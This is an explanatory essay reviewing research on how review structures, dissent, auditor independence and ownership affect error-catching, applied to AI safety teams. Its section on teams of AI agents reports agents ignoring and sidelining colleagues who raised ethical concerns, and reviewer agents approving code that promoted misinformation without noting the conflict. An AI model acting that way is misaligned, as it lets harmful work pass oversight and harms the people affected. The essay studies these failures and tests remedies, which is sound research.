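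There is less evidence on time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans. Every group used one of the two methods, so the experiment does not show how much time either adds to an ordinary discussion.

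The unhappiness that criticism causes may also be avoidable. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a business simulation. Contrary to earlier experiments, participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus or devil's advocacy. Dialectical inquiry also put their simulated firms in a better long-term position. Perhaps people take criticism better when it comes with an alternative, as it does in dialectical inquiry. A safety team could try proposing a different safeguard or a smaller release along with its objection.

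### Sincere and role-played dissent

An appointed critic may not believe the criticism. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this matters.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other members of her group, but which the researchers had written in advance. Two of the supposed members agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that this dissenter meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases, so any difference in the results came from what participants believed about the person making them. Afterwards, participants listed their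 thoughts, and the researchers counted these thoughts and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

In an early comparison of sincere and role-played dissent, role-played dissent mostly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. It also varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. Sincere dissent worked better than role-played dissent. In his summary of the research, the writer Ozan Varol (2018) reports little difference in original thinking between groups with an appointed devil's advocate and groups with no dissenter.

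Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, but nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. She also said that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so even a dissenter who is wrong makes it easier for others to think for themselves.

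A larger experiment with working adults supports the same conclusion. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from seeking mainly information that supported the option they favoured.

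These findings are compatible with Schwenk's. An appointed critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than someone with real doubts. An AI company that asks one of its developers to argue against a launch for an afternoon should expect some benefit, but less than from a reviewer who thinks the model might be unsafe.

A critic's sincerity probably matters less when the critic can demonstrate the fault. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, developers can reproduce the result, whatever the tester thinks of the model. Sincerity probably matters more for questions of judgement, such as how well a test predicts behaviour outside the laboratory.

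### Disagreement about the work and personal conflict

A critic can disagree without being hostile. De Dreu and Weingart describe an experiment by Carnevale and Probst in which participants expected to negotiate with someone. Those who expected a cooperative negotiation solved problems more flexibly and creatively than a control group. Merely expecting a hostile negotiation made participants substantially less flexible and creative.

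Most research on this distinction is not experimental. Researchers ask members of existing teams how often they disagree about the work (task conflict) and how much anger or friction there is between them (relationship conflict), then correlate the answers with the team's performance. Later studies added process conflict, which is about who should do what, and status conflict, which is about who ranks above whom. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give these average correlations with performance:

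| Meta-analysis | Evidence pooled | Task | Relationship | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 studies | −0.23 | −0.22 | – | – |
| de Wit | 116 studies | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.15 | – |
| Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* | 268 samples | −0.09 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.38 |

De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict and relationship conflict were both associated with worse team performance, to about the same degree. Management textbooks at the time taught that task conflict was mostly useful and that only relationship conflict did harm. A larger analysis by De Wit, Greer and Jehn, first published in 2012, found no overall link between task conflict and performance. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues found a weak negative correlation of −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. Their correlation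 for relationship conflict accounts for about 8%.

These correlations don't show that arguments make teams perform badly. De Dreu and Weingart acknowledge that failing teams have more to argue about and more reason to look for someone to blame. Yuan and colleagues also found a more negative correlation between task conflict and performance when team members rated their own performance, and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. Part of the correlation may therefore come from unhappy people answering every question negatively.

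Results also vary widely around the averages. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, the middle 80% of settings ranged from −0.48 to +0.30 for task conflict. The effect of task conflict seems to depend on whether it turns personal. De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation of −0.10 in studies where task and relationship conflict were weakly connected, and −0.35 where they usually occurred together. Seniority may also matter. De Wit found a correlation of +0.09 for top management teams and −0.21 for lower-level teams.

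Disagreement can also harm a team in ways that don't show up in its performance. In de Wit's analysis, task conflict correlated at −0.45 with trust between members. If the same is true between developers and reviewers, a reviewer who wins an argument may later hear less from the developers.

At an AI company, a dispute over whether a model is dangerous is task conflict, while a dispute over whether the safety team may delay the launch is closer to process or status conflict. The newer figures are much worse for process and status conflict. This is only a weak reason to settle who can stop a release before anyone wants to stop one, because the figures are correlations and come from conflict within teams rather than between them.

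### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can run a team of AI agents dozens of times and change only one thing about it, which nobody can do with a department of people. An agent here is a language model with a role set by written instructions and tools such as email or a code editor.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models used in the main tests. Each of the 12 tasks set a business goal against an ethical one. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, in a situation based on a real US law enforcement case. For example, a bank wanted 25% more profit from lending, and its most profitable customers included poor households that often paid late fees.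 In the other two, a software team built either a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis or one for recommending news articles.

The teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point scale for the ethics of their proposals. Some of this gap arose because single agents more often refused to write the proposal and got full marks for refusing. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. These scores were averages of ratings by seven language models from different developers, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing where each came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an ethicist.

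In the consultancies, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored these critics and then left them off later emails, so the final proposal was less likely to include their objections.

Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, an agent submitted an evaluation script designed to maximise misinformation. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. In another run, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while a second wrote code that ranked the most misleading articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent.

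Shen and colleagues also randomly generated 90 consultancies that differed in size, hierarchy, roles and lines of communication. None of these features made much difference to the ethics gap. The mix of agents mattered more, since adding agents told to ignore ethics lowered the ethics scores. This fits the view that structure matters less than the people in it and what they want, at least over the range of structures the researchers tried. They did not test blocking authority in any of the 90.

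With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size on the news recommender. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. One, GPT-4.1, had low ethics scores even as a single agent, and the other, GPT-5-mini, often failed to format its emails correctly.

### Attempts to close the gap

In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), four of the same researchers then looked for better team structures. They tested five Claude models on the sepsis and news tasks, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model. In the basic team, a project manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other.

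For the sepsis task, the agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the resulting system on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between these goals because no system could meet both on the test patients. Meeting the safety goal required catching at least 27 of the 28 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient even with no unnecessary treatment. Staying within budget meant treating at most 14 patients, which would miss at least half of the cases.

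The news task had a similar conflict, because the articles with the most views were mostly misinformation. The system had to recommend 50 articles, with at most 5% misinformation and at least five million views in total.

The researchers made these changes to the basic team:

- **Peer review.** A reviewer had to approve each module. The reviewers were extra agents paired with the coders, the other coders, or the manager.
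- **Safety review.** The same reviewers had instructions to consider the behaviour of the whole system and to request changes over any safety concern.
- **Group chat.** All nine agents could post messages to each other.
- **Safety lead.** One of the eight coders was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file, whoever had written it.
- **Shared or central responsibility.** Every coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system, or every coder had to report concerns to the manager.
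- **Safety document.** The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work.
- **Lead plus document.** The team had both.

On the sepsis task, the basic team running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The next table shows how many more cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, in percentage points.

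| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Safety document | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 15.9 | −0.6 |
| Lead plus document | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 |

Mythos Preview's gain of 84 points means its basic team caught fewer than one case in six on average, since no team can catch more than 100%. Only the lead and document together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The lead alone was the next most reliable but did not help Opus 4.1. Group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but did not help Opus 4.6.

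Peer review did not close the gap, whoever did the reviewing. Safety review did not close it either, even though the safety reviewers were explicitly told to look at the whole system. In terms of the escaped-defect model, they may have seen too little of it, since each checked one module at a time. Making every coder responsible for safety also failed to close the gap, even when the instructions included the exact command for testing the finished system. At least for these agents, it worked less well than making one agent responsible.

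A system can catch every case by treating everybody, so catching more cases did not necessarily make a system better. In the researchers' main analysis, 31% of the sepsis runs had a perfect safety score. Because the goals conflicted, a safety lead could raise the score by spending more of the hospital's money. Real safety teams often do something similar when they ask for a narrower release or stricter filters. But the experiment measured how much the teams gave up for safety more than how well they found mistakes.

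The results were smaller and less consistent on the news recommender. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore could not have predicted a model's gap here from its gap in the earlier test. Averaged over all five models, the safety lead alone added only 1.5 points to the basic team's score, which could easily be chance. The document alone added 5.3 points, and the two together added 8.5. A single agent scored 12.4 points above the basic team. The combination came within a few points of the single agent on every model except Opus 4.6, where it remained 8 points behind.

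### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent in a team leaves safety to the others. Darley and Latané showed the effect in people in 1968, when they staged an emergency and found that witnesses were less likely to help if they believed others had noticed it too. An agent that sticks to its own module is following instructions, which is usually what its developers want, but if all eight agents do so, nobody checks the finished system.

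To test the idea, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts of each run. It recorded whether any agent tested the complete system on real data, whether any found that the system was missing sepsis patients, and whether any then tried to fix the problem, quoting evidence for each answer. It also had the run's final score in advance, which may have influenced its answers even though it was instructed not to let that happen.

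The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups disappears after accounting for intermediate behaviours. Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than basic teams. The gap fell to 18.4 points after accounting for testing, to 16.8 after also accounting for the discovery of missed patients, and to 3.9 after also accounting for attempts to fix the problem. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

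Most of the reduction came from the last step, attempted fixes, which makes the figure less impressive. An agent that notices missed patients and changes the system to catch them will usually catch more, so attempting a fix is very close to the outcome itself. The researchers assigned the team structures at random, so the structures caused the differences in scores. The 84% is only a statistical association, because the behaviours were not assigned at random.

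The same analysis helps explain why the lead and the document worked well together. The three behaviours accounted for 76% of the improvement from a safety lead but only 6% of that from a document. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the lead got the team to test and repair the system, while the document made coders more cautious within their own modules.

On the news recommender, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and the result was not statistically significant. Agents in the basic teams discovered a problem in only 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, and never in Mythos Preview's runs. In earlier work by Shen and colleagues, single agents usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, whereas teams almost always left the safeguards out. Some of the gap may therefore come from design decisions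 that no agent made once the manager had divided up the job, rather than from faults that an agent saw and ignored.

### An ethics lead outside the chain of command

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a flat team of 11 agents and a hierarchy of 12 on the same ten consulting tasks. Here they put the ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation and gave it explicit authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, adding this lead raised the ethics score above that of a single agent, and adding a safety document as well raised it the most. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps between teams and single agents, but the other models showed smaller ones.

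The safety lead in the software tasks was embedded as one of the coders, while the ethics lead was independent. Both could overrule their colleagues. The researchers never tried both positions on the same task, so the results do not show which is better. But they suggest that authority over the whole product can help in either position, and that review without that authority may achieve little.

A lead would probably have a harder job with people in a company than with these agents. A human lead who rewrote a colleague's code without asking might win the argument, but colleagues might then stop reporting problems. The agents all worked towards a shared goal, and none was rewarded for finding fault. They had no pay, careers or launch bonuses, so the experiments could not test whether it matters who pays the reviewer. A field experiment with auditors in Gujarat did test this.

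But the gap may be larger than it would be in a company. Few engineering managers would forbid eight programmers to talk to each other and assign nobody to test the finished product. The tasks were also small. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so reviewers probably shared more blind spots with the coders than human colleagues would. All five models came from Anthropic. The researchers compared the computing costs of the arrangements, but these are a poor guide to how long a human team would wait for approval.

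The results apply more directly to companies that give development work to teams of AI agents. Such a company would have to test the team as well as the model, since a model that is cautious alone may not be cautious in a team of nine.

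## Auditors and risk officers: a field experiment and company records

A company that needs an outside audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, because reporting too many problems may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that removed this incentive at some factories and left it in place at others.

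### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required a yearly audit from factories with a high potential to pollute. A four-person team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the factory and the regulator. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed a false report.

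Even so, auditors, factories and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories that still chose their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

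- The researchers allotted each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

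Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas. They had put 73% of the factories just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The backchecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

The next table gives approximate figures for all pollutants, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

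| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors working under it still reported 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in backchecks.

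Some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the backchecks could reflect a real difference in pollution, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, but had no warning of a backcheck. Advance notice cannot explain much of the difference between the two audit systems, because auditors made appointments under both.

### The same auditors under both systems

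The new system changed how individual audit firms reported. Some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system than at factories under the old one. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the new system attracting more honest auditors cannot be the explanation. Extra income cannot explain the difference either, because it would have given a firm more resources for all its clients.

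One weakness of the comparison is that a firm could employ several teams, so different people may have visited the two kinds of factory. Another is that when the researchers compared each firm's readings with backchecks, the improvement within firms was about three-quarters of the overall improvement and no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the same firms reported more pollution under the new system is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reported it more accurately.

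### Which part of the new system worked

Factories under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some of them to fail alone. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the backchecks. Without backchecks, auditors could have kept the higher fee for themselves or passed some of it back to the factory. Random assignment would not have helped much if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements.

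The experiment offers hints about two of the parts, accuracy pay and backchecks. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories.) But that year the researchers also reassigned auditors and used the first year's readings to show them how their accuracy would be measured. Either change could have contributed to the rise. The evidence on backchecks is more tentative. After backchecks began under the old system, audit firms became more accurate at factories that had recently had one.

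Higher pay alone probably had little effect. Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking all the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price.

Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system had readings 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. A few factories under the old system had very high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11, although they gave good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

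The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. This fits the escaped-defect formula, in which accurate findings help only if somebody acts on them.

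The researchers estimated that the system cost about $1,300 more per factory and brought a benefit of $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive". They also warned that the effect might weaken after two years, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with auditors.

### Two teams in one credit-rating agency

Most AI safety teams belong to the company they check, so comparisons within a single company are useful. One comes from the market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank bundles loans or bonds and divides the bundle into slices, which it sells to investors. Investors in the safest slice are paid first, and that slice usually received the top rating, AAA. Many of these ratings proved badly wrong in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

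Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two teams at one of the three leading rating agencies. The ratings team assigned the original rating, dealt with the investment banks that put the CDOs together, and had to keep their business. The surveillance team monitored the CDOs afterward. Both teams used the same mathematical model, but its results depended on each team's assumptions about loan quality and how likely the loans were to fail together. The likelihood of loans failing together matters because a CDO's safest slice is unaffected by a few scattered failures but may lose money if many loans fail at once.

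The sample was 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007 whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating. On average, surveillance staff assumed a correlation between failures that was about 15% higher than the ratings team's assumption. They rated the loans at least one grade worse in 37% of cases and at least one grade better in only 10%. These changes raised the estimated risk of the whole bundle by about 5%.

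The surveillance team was also more accurate. When it had assumed a higher correlation for a CDO than the ratings team did, that CDO was more likely to lose its AAA rating later. The odds of a worse downgrade roughly doubled for each one-unit difference between the teams, but the average difference was only 0.116 units, which implies an increase of about 9%. The type of loan mattered far more, and disagreement about loan quality did not predict downgrades. The surveillance team was somewhat better informed about the risk, but investors would not have foreseen the collapse from its numbers.

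Griffin and Tang checked several other explanations for the disagreement between the two teams. The loans in a CDO could have changed after the rating, but the teams also disagreed about CDOs that were already complete. The mortgage market could have got worse in the meantime, but the teams disagreed before 2007 too. In an earlier version of the paper, Griffin and Tang also considered errors by the surveillance team, but errors would not explain why that team's assumptions predicted downgrades. They could not rule out that surveillance staff were better at the job, although the common view was that the ratings team had better pay and more staff.

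They attribute the difference to conflicts of interest, which is plausible. But the ratings team probably also had more discretion over its assumptions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of bringing in business.

If the agency had used the surveillance team's estimate of risk, at least one AAA slice in about 20% of the CDOs would have failed the agency's own test for that rating. Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency seems to have ignored such warnings. However, they describe checking only that the agency had not downgraded these slices before the first surveillance report, which does not show what it did afterwards.

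### Choosing a lenient rater

Banks selling CDOs could also choose between agencies, which could lower standards in two ways. A bank might collect several opinions and use the most favourable, which economists call rating shopping. Or an agency might relax its own standards to match a competitor's, which is known as catering.

The evidence on which of these happened is mixed. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that slices with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as would happen if banks shopped for ratings and dropped the less favourable ones. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that agencies raised ratings above what their models implied when a competitor had made more lenient assumptions. Both papers could be right, since one result concerns downgrades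 and the other defaults. A second opinion protects investors less if the seller chooses who gives it, or if both agencies are competing for the seller's business.

Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Strobl and Xia, who looked at ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

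AI companies that hire outside testers can also choose who tests them. A company that can drop a demanding tester before the next release may end up with lenient ones, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

### Risk officers at American banks

Banks employ risk officers to restrain the traders and executives who earn bonuses by taking risks. These officers' seniority and independence vary from bank to bank, and some may have little real power. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks with stronger risk officers lost less in the financial crisis.

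They studied 72 bank holding companies, the parent companies of American banks, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used annual reports and other public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index covered whether one officer was responsible for risk across the whole bank, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk.

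The main measure of danger was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or roughly the worst dozen days. This is a reasonable measure for risk officers, who cannot prevent every loss but ought to prevent ruinous ones. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls on the worst days of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns.

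In an earlier version from 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with a high index in 2006 also held fewer private-label mortgage securities, which are issued by private firms. A risk officer might influence this result more directly, because it reflects what the bank bought before the crisis.

The main rival explanation is that a bank with conservative executives may both avoid dangerous loans and appoint a powerful risk officer, who then has little to stop. Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's own evidence supports this. Banks whose shares did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. If banks had learned from the crisis, the worst-hit ones should have improved most.

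To deal with this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself across the years from 1995 to 2010. A bank tended to have lower risk in the year after its index was higher, which a permanently cautious culture cannot explain. A change in attitude still could, since a frightened board might sell risky assets and promote its risk officer at the same time. They used further statistical methods to separate the two explanations and concluded that changing attitudes did not fully explain the pattern. However, they believe both effects matter and are very hard to tell apart.

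Banks with a higher index were more profitable, especially during the crisis, so strong risk management does not seem to have been a large burden. This is relevant to AI companies that worry about the cost of oversight. However, a higher index was associated with higher share returns only in the crisis years. The lack of a reward from investors in ordinary years could tempt executives to make the kind of cuts that followed successful launches in the NASA simulation.

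The index also combines independence, seniority and board oversight, so it cannot show whether a bank should move its risk officers or just promote them. It records the formal arrangements that banks disclosed, which may differ from practice. Gujarat's old audit system would probably have scored well on a similar index of its written rules.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have more power than any of these auditors or risk officers, because companies cannot sell a new drug without the agency's approval. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promises to decide on 90% of applications within a set time. By 2008 the limit was six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according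 to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether approvals just before the deadline led to more safety problems. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if the FDA later required a "black box" warning, its strongest kind, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons. They originally reported severe problems in 14% of drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of other drugs.

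The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that the researchers had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for the 226 others. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not yet had a chance to review them. The percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few missed warnings could change them noticeably.

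Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the question again using data on 337 drugs. They first showed that deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals. For priority drugs, the chance of approving a drug still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines existed, approvals did not peak in the sixth month.

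Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are so rare, and the data are compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to over 30.

Difficult drugs may simply take longer to review. If reviewers approve an obviously safe drug in four months and argue about a worrying one until the deadline, the worrying drug will probably have more problems later, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. They also compared drugs that were similar on such measures. The link between approval near the deadline and later problems remained, but these methods cannot remove differences that nobody recorded.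 Some of the comparison drugs had missed the deadline and were presumably difficult too, which is slight evidence against difficulty as the explanation.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens late in the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and agrees on the wording of the drug's label. They found that drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an expert committee. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff also complained that they had too little time for debate. AI safety staff may face similar pressure when companies shorten their release cycles, as OpenAI has. That pressure could affect the instructions and safeguards that come with a model as well as the decision to release it.

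The deadlines got useful drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues allow that the benefits may have been larger than the harm. But the power to block a product did not protect reviewers from time pressure, especially since the FDA risked losing the fees if it missed the deadlines. By 2008, those fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

### How AI safety teams resemble auditors

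Like a Gujarat auditor under the old system, an AI company's safety team is paid by the organisation it checks. Its staff may be more exposed to pressure than an auditor, because an audit firm that loses one factory still has other clients, while a safety researcher has a single employer, which also decides promotions.

Safety teams usually have much better access than the Gujarat auditors, who spent about three days a year at each factory, on dates the factory knew in advance. Safety staff may be able to read training records, run tests whenever they like and ask engineers what worries them. This should help them find more problems, but it does not give them a reason to report what they find. The Gujarat auditors had the equipment to measure pollution accurately but often reported false numbers.

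These studies mostly concern pay and independence, and none measured the effect of daily contact. Randomly assigning auditors in Gujarat probably replaced some familiar auditors with strangers, but this happened alongside the other changes, so its effect can't be isolated. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, who suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment showed that incentives can change the reports of auditors who visit three times a year, but a safety researcher who has spent two years helping to train a model has much stronger ties to the people under review.

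Frequently replacing reviewers would weaken those ties, but new reviewers have to learn the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay with a client for more than a year when the work takes a long time to learn, as with a company's accounts. The same is probably true of a large AI model.

The studies also provide little evidence of how much time independent review takes. Factories kept running during audits, and the surveillance team started work only after the ratings team had finished. Ellul and Yerramilli measured profits, not how long banks took to make decisions. The drug research treats speed as a possible cause of safety problems, not as a result of how the FDA organised its reviewers.

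Paying safety staff for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would require a second measurement that everybody trusts. The engineering colleges could test the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Much AI safety work is harder to judge.

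## Software records and surveys

Software companies' records make failures easier to count. Version control systems log who changed each file and when, and bug trackers list what later needed repair. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) used Microsoft's records to test whether the way the company organised its developers could predict which parts of Windows Vista would fail.

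### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

Several thousand engineers worked on Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code. The code compiled into 3,404 binaries, the files a computer runs. For each binary, Nagappan and colleagues counted failures in the first six months after release and calculated eight measures of how its developers fitted into the company.

They explain the measures with an imaginary company called XYZ, which has 100 employees in three divisions. Its engineers edited one binary 250 times before release. Three of the measures work like this:

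- Depth of ownership is how far down the hierarchy a single manager's staff made more than 75% of the edits. The staff of one manager, two levels below the head of a division, made 190 of the 250 edits (76%), so the depth is 2. A deeper owner is closer to the code.
- Organisational code ownership is the share of edits that came from the owner's division. That division made 200 of the 250 edits, or 80%.
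- The intersection factor is the number of divisions that made more than 10% of the edits. The other two divisions made 40 and 10 edits, and the threshold is 25, so the factor is 2.

The other measures were the number of engineers who had edited the binary, the number who had since left the company, the number of edits, and two more measures of how concentrated the work was. Nagappan and colleagues expected more failures in a binary if people from many parts of the company had edited it and no manager near the code was responsible for it.

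They used the eight measures in a statistical model that classified each binary as failure-prone or not, and compared this model with others that used different information. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

| Information used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation of developers | 86.2% | 84.0% |
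| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests exercised | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational measures had the highest precision and missed the fewest failure-prone binaries. They remained good predictors in 50 repeated tests, each of which built the model on a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. The number of bugs found before release had the lowest precision and missed more than a third of the failure-prone binaries, so it was a poor guide to how many faults remained.

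Nagappan and colleagues showed that the measures predict failures, but not that the organisation's structure caused them. The most complicated parts of an operating system probably need engineers from several divisions, and might fail more often under any structure. Managers may also assign extra engineers to a binary that already has problems. Some of the measures aren't purely organisational. The number of edits was also one of the three measures of code churn, and the number of engineers depends partly on how much work a binary needed.

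The data also cover only people who edited Vista's code, so they leave out testers who reported faults without changing the code. The results are some reason to give each part of a system a clear owner, as the experiments with AI agents also suggested, but they don't show whom a safety team should report to.

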